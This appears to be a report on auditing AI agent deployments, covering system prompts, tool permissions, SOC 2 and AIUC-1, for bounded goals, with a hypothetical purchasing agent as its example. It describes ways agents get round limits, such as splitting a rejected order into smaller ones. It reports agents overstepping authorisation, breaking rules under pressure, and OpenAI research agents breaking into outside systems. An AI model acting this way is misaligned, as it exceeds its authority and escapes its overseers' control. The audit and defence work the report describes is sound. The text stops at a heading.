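# Auditing the prompts, tool permissions and code of third-party AI agents for bounded goals

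## The parts of an agent deployment and the meaning of bounded goals

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the cycle repeats until the work ends. Businesses use agents to answer customers, fix software and order supplies. The deployer, the organisation that configures and runs the agent, usually buys access to the model from a model provider, the company that trains and serves it. The deployer supplies the other parts: standing instructions, connections to its own systems, spending limits, and the program that repeatedly calls the model.

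Most of that added material exists as files and settings, which an outside auditor can ask to read. An auditor looking for bounded goals worries that an agent with a purchasing account or a customer database might pursue an aim with no natural end, and keep using money, access and time for as long as it had them. But the files do not contain the agent's decisions. Unlike ordinary accounting software, where a programmer wrote every step beforehand, an agent relies on a model to produce each step at the moment of use, and the deployer has usually never seen the model's internals.

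Public information is also limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It found no published information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in. Anyone who wants to know how a particular agent is set up will mostly need the deployer's own files.

### How an agent works

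A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how such a model suggests a list of steps, and the user then opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand. With an agent, software does these tasks.

The deployer starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation or task, and then adds tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a stock lookup or an order form. It usually runs with a credential, which is a password or access key that the receiving system recognises. The function and credential together make up a tool grant. An auditor needs to see both, because a function called "read stock" may run on a key that also permits deleting the stock records. Many agents also have memory, which is text that the software saves and feeds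 back to the model later, sometimes after weeks.

Scaffold code (also called orchestration code, or a harness) connects these parts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the usual cycle in a few lines of pseudocode. The software waits for an event, fetches the relevant memory, and builds a system prompt from the agent's identity, that memory, the available tools and the session so far. It then sends the text to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The cycle stops at a maximum count or when some termination condition holds. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a similar loop, but its stated ending is when the model delivers a result instead of calling another tool. These endings are very different to an auditor, because software enforces the maximum count while the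 second ending depends on the model's output.

The model only emits text that names a function and some arguments. A program then acts on that text or rejects it, so the model never places an order itself. *Agentao* (2026) presents a runtime for such agents in which the model only proposes actions. The runtime decides whether to carry out each one, and sets the manner and the limits. Any limit that does not rely on the model's cooperation must therefore be enforced in the runtime or further downstream.

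A person may start the loop by typing a request, or a scheduler may start it on a timer. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a system called Hive that supports two arrangements. In one, the agent registers its own recurring timer, which triggers it indefinitely. In the other, a timer in the operating system wakes a supervising program, which decides when to start each agent and what work to give it. Hive's production deployment uses the outside timer for every agent because agents that kept their own loops going tended to stop silently. An auditor has a separate reason to prefer the outside timer, since an agent that can write its own timer can extend how long it runs.

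### Who controls which part

No single company controls a whole agent deployment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a chain that runs from model developers through platform, system and tooling providers to the deployer and its end users. One organisation may fill several of these roles. In the simplest common case, the model provider controls the model, the deployer controls the system prompt, the scaffold code, the scheduler and most of the credentials, and a tool supplier controls the code of any tool the deployer did not build. An auditor hired by the deployer therefore gets good access to the parts the deployer controls, but often none to the model or the tool supplier's code.

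Much of the traffic between deployer and tool supplier now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Its maintainers report that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application that contains the agent; it keeps the full conversation, handles authorisation and enforces security policy. Clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. A server provides tools, and it may run on the deployer's own machine or be a remote service run by another company.

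A server offers a list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a schema for the arguments the tool accepts, and a plain-language description. The model selects tools based on these entries and its prompts, so the tool supplier writes part of the model's input. The list may change over time and may differ with the credentials used to request it, so an auditor who fetches it with an administrator's key may see tools that the agent never gets, or miss tools that it does get. A server can also attach annotations about how a tool behaves, which the specification requires clients to treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

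The specification also requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. An auditor who knows only that an agent uses MCP therefore knows how it connects to its tools, but not whether these controls are in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, notes that the security of such controls depends on how carefully people implement them, whatever the protocol guarantees.

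### A purchasing agent, and two kinds of limit

A hypothetical manufacturer deploys an agent to buy parts. The system prompt tells it to keep 60 parts above their reorder levels (the stock counts at which the firm wants to buy more), to stop when all 60 are, and never to spend over $10,000 a day. Its four tools read stock, search suppliers, send email and place orders. The order tool's code rejects any order above $2,000. The scaffold code ends each run after at most 40 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the handling of its reply. A scheduler starts a new run every hour.

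| Setting | Where it sits | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 60 parts above reorder level, then stop | System prompt | Written |
| At most $10,000 a day | System prompt only | Written |
| At most $2,000 an order | Code of the order tool | Enforced |
| At most 40 turns a run | Scaffold code | Enforced |
| One run started every hour | Scheduler | Enforced timing, with no end date |

A written limit is text that the model reads and may or may not follow. An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies, whatever the model outputs. The two dollar figures look alike in a summary of the agent's controls, but only the per-order limit is enforced. If the model submits an order for $2,400, the tool rejects it. If the model has already spent $10,000 that day and submits another order for $1,500, nothing in this deployment rejects it, because no program adds up the day's orders. The daily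 limit therefore holds only to the extent that the model follows it.

IMDA draws a related distinction between an agent's action-space, which its tools and their permissions determine, and its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Its guidance tells deployers to prefer deterministic limits, so that they keep an agent away from a tool by blocking the call rather than by prompting the model not to use it. The Frontier Model Forum also sees value in limits that sit outside the agent's reasoning loop and that nobody can override by manipulating the text the model sees.

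Enforcement covers only what the programmer thought to check. MCP recommends passing a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible engineering, but if the code checks only the size of each order, a model whose $2,400 order is rejected can use the error message to split it into two orders of $1,200.

### What makes a goal bounded

A bounded goal is an aim that can be completed and that requires only limited means, reach and time. An auditor can test for one by asking three questions. Can the aim be finished? Does finishing it take only limited means, including money, access and influence over other people and systems? Does the pursuit end within a limited time?

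These tests apply to the agent's goal, and limits on what the agent can do don't settle whether that goal is bounded. Suppose the manufacturer had told its agent to get the lowest parts costs it possibly could, and left every other setting alone. The caps on orders and turns would still apply, but the goal would be unbounded, because there is always a cheaper supplier to look for and more money or more turns would always help. The distinction is easy to miss because computer science also uses the phrase "bounded rationality", which refers to the limited information, time and computing power of whoever is choosing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) borrows the phrase to describe agents as pursuing goals under bounded resources, but goals pursued that way can still be unbounded.

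A single run of the purchasing agent can pass the tests of completion and duration even though the deployment as a whole is a standing activity. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates invariant goals, which an agent must maintain continuously, such as a positive bank balance, from transient goals, which it can set aside once it reaches a target, such as charging a battery to 80%. "Keep 60 parts above their reorder levels" is an invariant goal. Adding "Stop when they are" gives each run a transient goal, but the scheduler starts another run an hour later, indefinitely. That is not a problem in itself, since a firm needs parts every week, but an auditor who reports that the goal is bounded should say whether the word applies to the run or to the deployment.

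How hard the agent pursues the aim also matters. If it sought the greatest possible certainty that all 60 parts were above their levels, it would never have a reason to stop ordering. Stock counts may be out of date and deliveries may fail, so each extra order would make it slightly more certain. The agent therefore needs a standard for how much certainty is enough.

The classic account of such a standard is the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953). In his example, a house seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, without waiting to see whether a better one comes. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon called this satisficing and added that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. A standard that can move is a problem for an audit. The reorder levels are the purchasing agent's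 standard of good enough, and if the agent could raise them, it could satisfy the wording of its prompt and never finish.

*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a formal version of the same idea. The agent starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a human buyer might take, ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top slice. If the slice is the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's.

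This guarantee is real but loose, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent that deals with the same suppliers every hour is in a situation close to a repeated game. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. The purchasing agent has no mechanism that limits how strongly it optimises, only an instruction in its prompt to show restraint.

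### Three claims that an audit might support

"The agent's goals are bounded" can mean at least three things, and auditors, deployers and their customers may interpret it differently.

The most modest claim is "these limits are configured". Static review, examining files and settings without running the agent, is the right method for checking it. The auditor finds the sentence in the prompt that sets the $10,000 limit, the $2,000 check in the order tool and the number 40 in the loop, and then needs evidence that these files are the ones in use. All the limits in the example pass this review, including the daily one, which is configured as a sentence.

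"The agent cannot exceed this ceiling" is a much stronger claim. A capability ceiling is the most an agent could do under its enforced limits, whatever it is trying to achieve. To establish one, the auditor has to disregard the written limits, assume the worst possible output from the model at every turn, and work out what the surrounding software would let through. Most of the work is still reading code and permissions, but the auditor has to check every route to the same effect, because one overlooked route is enough to make the claim false. Testing also helps. IMDA's advice on deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, suggests attempting disallowed actions to see whether the restrictions work. In the example, $2,000 is a ceiling on a single order through the order tool, but the $10,000 figure is not part of any ceiling.

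The claim "the agent does not want more" is about the model, which the deployer did not make. "Want" is shorthand for what the model would go on to do if nothing stopped it. The prompt shows only what the deployer asked for, so evidence about the model's dispositions has to come from watching it across many varied situations, including some where the limits are loose or missing and it could plausibly take more than the task needs, and from whatever the model provider can show about its training and testing. A clean record under tight limits is weak evidence, because an agent that would stop at 60 stocked parts without a limit can leave the same logs as one that would order more if the order tool allowed it.

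Either the second or the third claim can be true without the other. A model with no inclination to overspend may hold a credential that would let it empty the account, and a tool may let a model buy almost nothing even though the model would buy without end if it could. A deployer worried about next month's losses may only need to know the spending ceiling. Someone deciding whether to give the same agent wider permissions needs to know whether the third claim is true, which the configuration files will not show.

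## What SOC 2 and AI agent certification audits test

Many deployers already pay for an outside examination of how they run their software, and they often send the report to customers who ask about an agent. It is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an independent firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) gives its opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, certifies AI agents specifically.

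SOC 2 reports are for a company's customers, so a manufacturer whose purchasing agent only buys parts for its own use has little need for one. Suppose the manufacturer now also runs the agent for a few neighbouring factories for a fee, and those factories want some assurance before they hand over their budgets.

### The steps of a SOC 2 engagement

Management first chooses which system the report will cover and which of five categories to include: Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality and Privacy. Security is compulsory, and companies add the others according to what they have promised their customers (Fitzgerald, 2026, *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Management then describes the system and its controls in writing, and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting the company's commitments.

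The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The current set dates from 2017 and has 61 criteria, 33 of them under Security. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", features the auditor may consider. The company designs its own controls. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, these controls need not address every point if they materially meet the criterion.

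Auditors test controls in four ways, and the purchasing agent offers an example of each:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks an engineer who may edit the system prompt.
- Observation: the auditor watches the engineer make an edit.
- Inspection: the auditor reads the approval record for an edit, or the list of people who hold the order tool's key.
- Re-performance: the auditor repeats the control, for example by submitting a $2,400 order in a test copy and checking that the tool rejects it.

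Inquiry is the weakest of these methods, and auditors should not base a conclusion on it alone. Re-performance is the most useful for telling whether a limit is enforced or only written, because when a limit is only written, like the $10,000 daily cap, there is no program for the auditor to test.

For controls that people carry out many times, the auditor usually tests a sample. Say engineers edited the prompt 60 times in six months, and three of the edits had no approval. An auditor who picks 15 edits at random has a 41% chance of missing all three. Sampling also needs a complete list to draw from. If engineers edit the prompt in a web console that keeps no history, there is no such list, and the auditor may sample the code changes without noticing that prompt changes are missing. (The complete texts that the software sends to the model are a different thing to sample again, and can contain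 much more than the prompt.)

When a sampled edit lacks approval, the auditor records an exception, which the report lists, often with management's reply. The auditor then decides whether the exceptions add up to a failure to meet a criterion. An auditor who finds no material failure gives an unqualified opinion. Particular failures lead to a qualified opinion that names them, and pervasive failures lead to an adverse opinion. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence disclaims any opinion. Because an unqualified report can still contain exceptions, a customer who cares about prompt edits should read the test results as well as the opinion.

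Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a compliance vendor's page, gives the usual distinction between the two types of report. Type 1 covers whether the company designed its controls properly, and Type 2 covers whether they operated effectively over a period. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could show that the manufacturer has a sensible rule requiring a second person to approve prompt edits. A Type 2 report for January to June would show whether people followed the rule. For an agent whose prompt changes ten times a month, the Type 2 report is much better evidence. But it covers only those six months, and a team can rewrite the prompt in July, before customers receive the report.

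### When the model provider is outside the scope

KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* describes a subservice organisation as a vendor whose controls a company needs, along with its own, to meet its commitments. KSM also calls the language "very subjective", and whether a model provider fits the description can depend on what the company has promised. If the manufacturer promises to keep its customers' prices confidential, and those prices go into the text it sends to the model, keeping the promise depends partly on how the provider handles that text. If the manufacturer promises only that its website will be available, the provider may count as an ordinary vendor.

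Management can treat a subservice organisation in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor tests them, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's service and the controls that the company assumes the supplier has. The auditor doesn't test those controls but examines how the company monitors the supplier, which often means checking that someone reads the supplier's own SOC 2 report every year.

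A large model provider is unlikely to open its controls to the auditor of each business that buys access, so a carve-out is the natural choice. *A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, observes that AI developers rarely grant the access outsiders would need to check their software. A carve-out works reasonably well for cloud storage, because another auditor has tested the storage company's security and the two reports complement each other. It works less well for a model. The provider's SOC 2 report may show that the provider protects the text it receives and controls who can change its servers, but it won't show whether the model stops buying once all 60 parts are above their reorder levels. Neither report covers that question, even if both auditors do their work correctly.

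### Access and change criteria in the purchasing agent

Three of the 2017 criteria apply most directly to an agent's configuration. CC6.1 requires a company to protect its information assets with access controls. CC6.3 requires it to grant, change and remove access based on people's roles and the system's design, while considering least privilege (no more access than the job needs) and separation of duties. CC8.1 requires it to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures.

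| Criterion | What an auditor could check in the purchasing agent | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1, protecting access | Where the order tool's key is stored and which programs and people can use it | A well-guarded key that can spend far more than the task needs |
| CC6.3, least privilege | Whether the stock tool's key can also delete stock records | A minimal set of permissions that serves an endless task |
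| CC8.1, changes | Whether someone other than the writer tested and approved each prompt edit | An approved edit that removes the stopping condition |

None of these criteria mentions agents, so the auditor has to decide how they apply. CC6.3 clearly applies to tool grants, since the software uses a credential much as an employee would. CC8.1 is more open to interpretation. A prompt edit can change what the agent does as much as a code edit can, but a company's change procedure may cover only code. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own change. An auditor who applies that rule to the prompt, the 40-turn cap and the scheduler's settings will learn a good deal about who can loosen the agent's limits. The auditor needs separate evidence that the approved versions are the ones running.

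The manufacturer could instead give the agent the open-ended instruction to get the lowest parts costs it possibly can. An engineer drafts the edit, a colleague tests it and sees the agent find cheaper bolts, and a manager approves it. The log records all of this, so CC8.1 passes. CC6.1 and CC6.3 also pass, because nobody has changed the keys or the access list. The manufacturer can get an unqualified Type 2 report even though the agent now has an aim it can never complete.

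According to BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, a SOC 2 audit measures a company against its service commitments and system requirements, which the company itself sets. If the company never promised its customers that the agent would stop, an agent that doesn't stop breaks no commitment.

The customers could also get more out of SOC 2 by insisting that the manufacturer promise, in the contract and the system description, that the agent will spend at most $10,000 a day. The auditor would then have to look for a control that enforces that limit, and should find that a sentence in a prompt is a poor control. Similarly, a commitment to end each run once the parts are in stock would give the auditor a stopping condition to test, most naturally under Processing Integrity, the category that covers whether a system does its work completely, accurately and as authorised. SOC 2 can therefore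 support a claim about limits if somebody negotiates the right commitment first, but it gives the auditor no reason to look for a missing one.

### The planned AI revisions

As of early December 2026, the AICPA has no AI-specific SOC 2 criteria in force. In October it published draft criteria that add AI to the points of focus. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the subjects: AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them sooner.

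Fitzgerald gives more detail on the blog of Secureframe, which sells SOC 2 software and so gains when readers feel they need to prepare. The draft cuts the 61 criteria to 50. By one count that Fitzgerald cites, 17 of the 50 have AI language in their points of focus. Several changes would help an auditor of the purchasing agent. Change management grows from one criterion to three. A point of focus on access controls covers prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in text that a model reads. Another, on vendors, covers evaluating outside components, including AI models and plugins, so the manufacturer could expect questions about why it trusts its model even if it carves out the provider. The numbering will cause some confusion, because CC8.1 means change management today and vendor management in the draft.

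The AI material is all in points of focus, which companies need not satisfy one by one, and the draft acknowledges that guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still in development. The AICPA's list of subjects does not include whether an agent's task has an end. The closest subject is the risk of automated decisions. An auditor could reasonably raise open-ended aims there, but two auditors might well handle them differently. The AICPA is also revising its criteria for management's description of the system, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). If that description had to set out each agent's task, tools and stopping conditions, customers could question them even where no criterion applied.

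### How far to trust the auditor

The reliability of a SOC 2 report also depends on the work behind it, and in 2026 the AICPA raised concerns about that work. US accounting firms check one another through peer review. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026), a May bulletin for peer reviewers, includes an item on the hours firms spend on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to firms performing these engagements in higher volumes. According to the compliance firm CertPro, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of such peer reviews from 1 June.

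Many companies buy a tool that gathers SOC 2 evidence automatically, and the tool's vendor may also recommend an auditor. An auditor who relies on a vendor for both clients and evidence has a reason to avoid raising problems. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's work on this problem covers conflicts of interest, advertising, referrals and audit evidence. The magazine has also reported warnings from CPAs that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the credibility of SOC work.

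The concern is greater for agents because a tool can automatically confirm that every code change has an approval, but somebody has to read the prompt to notice that an approved change removed the word "stop". A firm that budgets very few hours for an engagement will probably not read the prompt.

As in most auditing, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to keep the client happy. Professional rules on independence limit the damage but don't remove the incentive. They include rules for when a CPA firm also helps a client install compliance software, which KSM discusses.

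### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 sets requirements for what an agent may do with its tools.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes several of these requirements. Its example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. Four items in the standard cover evidence that the company has restricted tool calls. D003.1 covers the configuration that authorises and validates the calls, D003.2 covers limits on rates or transactions, and D003.3 covers records of the calls. D003.4,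 human approval for sensitive actions, is an optional supplement. Under D004.1, an assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

For the purchasing agent, this is a clear improvement on SOC 2. An assessor working through D003.2 would ask what limits the order tool enforces, find the $2,000 check, and have good reason to ask why nothing adds up the day's spending. The D004.1 tests could include splitting a $2,400 order in two, which the existing code would allow. Such checks give evidence about whether the configured limits create a capability ceiling, but weaker evidence about the agent's goal. If the prompt tells the agent to get the lowest possible costs, searching for cheaper suppliers at three in the morning is within its intended scope, so a test for out-of-scope decisions would not flag it.

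AIUC told the FSB that an assessment of the foundation model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under proper control. For high-risk uses, it recommends that the evidence include versions of the model and its components, prompts, retrieval sources, tools, permissions, memory and human-approval points. It also wants configurations, activity logs, demonstrations and test results that show both how the company designed a control and whether the control worked. This is advice to regulators, so an AIUC-1 audit need not collect every item, but the materials are very close to what an auditor of bounded goals would request.

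AIUC also advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, because it may not show the steps the model used. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences. For the purchasing agent, the auditor would give more weight to a log of 30 orders than to the model's written assurance that it was being careful.

Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February, says that it gathers the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC tests quarterly, which is more frequent than the yearly reports that are normal in compliance work, but an agent that starts every hour will run about 2,200 times between tests. Reassessing an agent whenever there is a material change, as AIUC's response to the FSB recommends, would address this problem better than a fixed schedule. The response counts changes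 to system prompts, tools, credentials, transaction authority, memory and the agent's planning horizon as material. If an engineer replaced "keep 60 parts in stock" with "get the lowest costs", a company that followed the recommendation would have the new prompt tested without waiting for the next quarter.

By the time Sensiba, another accounting firm, gained provisional accreditation, the auditor group also included Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Here too, the company that wants the certificate pays for the audit. KPMG's announcement of its own AIUC-1 certification describes AIUC's business as combining certification, auditing and insurance for agents, which gives AIUC more complicated incentives than an ordinary auditor has. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a financial reason to test the agent properly, which most auditors lack. But AIUC also has a reason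 to want many companies certified, since they are its most likely insurance customers. Which incentive is stronger will depend on how much of the loss AIUC covers itself rather than passing to other insurers. KPMG has cautioned that certification doesn't eliminate risk, and that confidence will take "continued monitoring, testing and human accountability", CFO Dive reported.

The AICPA and AIUC have since formed a partnership, which Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reported in October. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as a combination of the two schemes. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is in a pilot phase and a full launch is expected in early 2027. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 is good at showing whether people followed their procedures over several months, and AIUC-1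 adds attempts to make the agent misbehave. However, unless the final version also tests whether the agent's task has an end, the manufacturer's cost-cutting agent could plausibly pass both parts.

### Who can demand an audit

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 are both voluntary. For most deployers, the pressure to undergo either one comes from customers, who can refuse to sign without a report or add a right of audit to the contract. A right of audit can be more useful than either scheme because the customer decides what the auditor reads. The neighbouring factories could ask for the system prompt, the tool permissions, the loop's settings and the change history of each, plus advance notice of any changes. A small customer will often lack the bargaining power to get this. An insurer may have more, since it can make a review a condition of cover.

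Regulated industries are further ahead on audit rights. AIUC notes that the FSB's consultation report discusses access and audit rights over suppliers, along with pooled audits, in which several institutions share one examination. The FSB can't compel companies to act, but its members include regulators who can. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to secure rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. A bank that outsourced purchasing to the manufacturer's agent might be able to use these rights to demand its files, but purchasing probably wouldn't count as a critical or important function.

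General AI law offers limited help with auditing agents. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law covers large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. It might eventually produce useful evidence about the model inside the purchasing agent, but it gives nobody a right to inspect the manufacturer's prompt, the key to its order tool or the code that restarts the agent every hour.

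## Limits written in the system prompt

An auditor who has obtained the system prompt can start by coding it, which means assigning each sentence to a category from a fixed list, much as social scientists do with interview transcripts. Without a list, an auditor can easily read a long, sensible prompt as cautious and miss the one line that sets the agent's aim.

### Coding the prompt

Seven items cover most of what matters for boundedness. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

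| Item | What the auditor looks for | In the purchasing agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The result the agent should bring about | 60 parts above their reorder levels |
| Completion | A checkable state that would satisfy the objective | Yes, the stock counts show it |
| Stopping condition | A sentence telling the agent to end its work | Stop when all 60 parts are above their levels |
| Permitted means | The tools, money and people the agent may use | Nothing |
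| Prohibitions | Things the agent must not do | Never spend over $10,000 a day |
| When blocked | What to do if the rules prevent completion | Nothing |
| Conflicts | Instructions that can clash, and which one wins | Stock levels against the daily limit, with no ranking |

Missing instructions matter as much as written ones. Suppose prices rise and the day's $10,000 runs out with 12 parts still below their levels. The agent must then either miss its objective or break its prohibition. The word "never" suggests that the prohibition takes priority, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to stop and report the shortfall.

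Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for AI models) contain coding schemes that an auditor could borrow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, wrote an "authorization contract" for each task, consisting of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside it. They judge completion and overstepping separately, because an agent can finish a job and still exceed its authority. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, use a rubric that ties every prohibition to a clause the agent can read and records any exceptions. Auditors could usefully do the same, because a limit that nobody can trace to a clause is probably the auditor's own assumption.

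Two people should code the prompt independently and compare results, because even experts disagree about written limits. Caldwell and colleagues report that when five experts reviewed 100 records of agents working under a stated scope, all five agreed on whether the agent had crossed it in only 68. If two coders can't agree on whether "parts" includes tools, the model could also read the word either way.

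Model providers train their models to put the provider's rules above a deployer's instructions, so a model might refuse to lie to a supplier about a rival bid even if the deployer instructs it to in the system prompt. The auditor should check the prompt for conflicts with the provider's published rules. But those rules mostly concern harm and honesty, and they are unlikely to define when a purchasing agent has bought enough bolts.

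### Three ways to word the job

"Keep these parts above reorder level" describes a state that the agent can reach and check. "Minimise parts cost" is open-ended because it doesn't specify a cost at which the agent can stop. Auditors can't code a goal as bounded or open-ended from the verb alone, since "Pick the cheapest of these three quotes" also minimises cost but ends after one comparison.

"Never give up until the order is placed" is harder to classify. It has an end point, so a coder who checks only for completion will pass it. But if no supplier has the part, the agent can't place the order and must keep looking for a way around every obstacle. The wording therefore fails the tests of limited means and limited time.

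There is evidence that this kind of wording changes behaviour. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office jobs in seven invented organisations. Each job came with a rule that made full completion impossible, so the only compliant choice was to stop short and report. The researchers then ran the same jobs while pressing the agent to persist. They told it "don't stop until it's fully done", kept the agent software's default instructions to continue working, and sent up to six automatic reminders when it stopped early.

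With persistence, the violation rate for a rule rose from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it, and from 32.2% to 43.6% when it appeared only in an internal document. The study tested the three changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of one sentence. However, half of the additional violations came before any reminder, when only the opening instructions were in place.

Deployers often write something like "follow the purchasing policy" and leave the actual limits in the policy. In this study, 98.3% of the document violations under persistence wording came after the model had already been shown the rule. When coding an agent, an auditor should therefore give a limit in a linked document less credit than one in the instructions themselves. The auditor should also ask whether the agent software adds its own persistence wording, which may not appear in the deployer's file.

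Jiang and Tang's *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists conditions that can push agents to break their rules even when no one tells them to, including short deadlines, tight budgets and rigid rules that don't fit the situation. For each condition, a coder can also check whether the prompt gives a stuck agent a permitted way out, such as "if the money runs out, email the buyer and end the run".

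Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. This is only a correlation, and agents that ask may be more careful to begin with. Still, a deployer can easily add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to consult the user, which is worth doing if somebody will read the agent's message.

### Why a written limit is weak evidence

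An open-ended objective in the prompt should count as strong evidence that an agent's goal is unbounded, while a written limit should count as only weak evidence that it is bounded. Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence changes a prior belief, shows how large the difference can be. The figures in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 200 deployments, the agent's goal is bounded in 100 and unbounded in the other 100, so an auditor who knows nothing else should start with a 50% probability that a given agent's goal is bounded. If a written limit appears in 95 of the bounded deployments and 60 of the unbounded ones, then 95 of the 155 deployments with a limit are bounded. Finding a limit therefore raises the auditor's estimate from 50% to about 61%.

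Now suppose an open-ended objective appears in 40 of the unbounded deployments and only 2 of the bounded ones. If an auditor finds one, the probability that the deployment is unbounded rises from 50% to about 95%, because 40 of the 42 deployments with such an objective are unbounded.

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in one group than in the other. It is 95/60, or about 1.6, for the written limit and 40/2, or 20, for the open-ended objective. If a prompt contains both, and the two findings are independent within each group, the odds of unboundedness are 20 × 60/95, or about 12.6 to 1. The written limit therefore lowers the probability of unboundedness only slightly, from about 95% to about 93%.

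The invented figures reflect how easy it is to write a limit, which a deployer may paste in from a template or add because a customer asked for it. They also reflect that a limit works only if the model prioritizes it over the objective when the two conflict. An open-ended objective doesn't depend on that choice, since the agent becomes unbounded just by following the prompt.

By the same numbers, a missing limit is more informative than a present one, because 5 bounded and 40 unbounded deployments have none. Finding no limit therefore raises the belief that a deployment is unbounded to about 89%. An auditor who finds three limits and treats them as independent would reach 80% belief that the deployment is bounded. That figure is probably too high, because a deployer who pastes in one limit probably pastes in the other two with it.

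Limits written in a system prompt are some evidence that an agent's goals are bounded, although designers are right not to rely on them as controls. Some security specialists would give prompts no credit. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

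OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) examines why the company's research agents broke into outside systems during a test. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its baseline when OpenAI used the system prompt and harness from its coding product. OpenAI changed both together, so the prompt may account for only part of the drop. Still, a prompt can be part of a setup that works, and its value depends on how often a given model follows it.

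### How often agents break written limits

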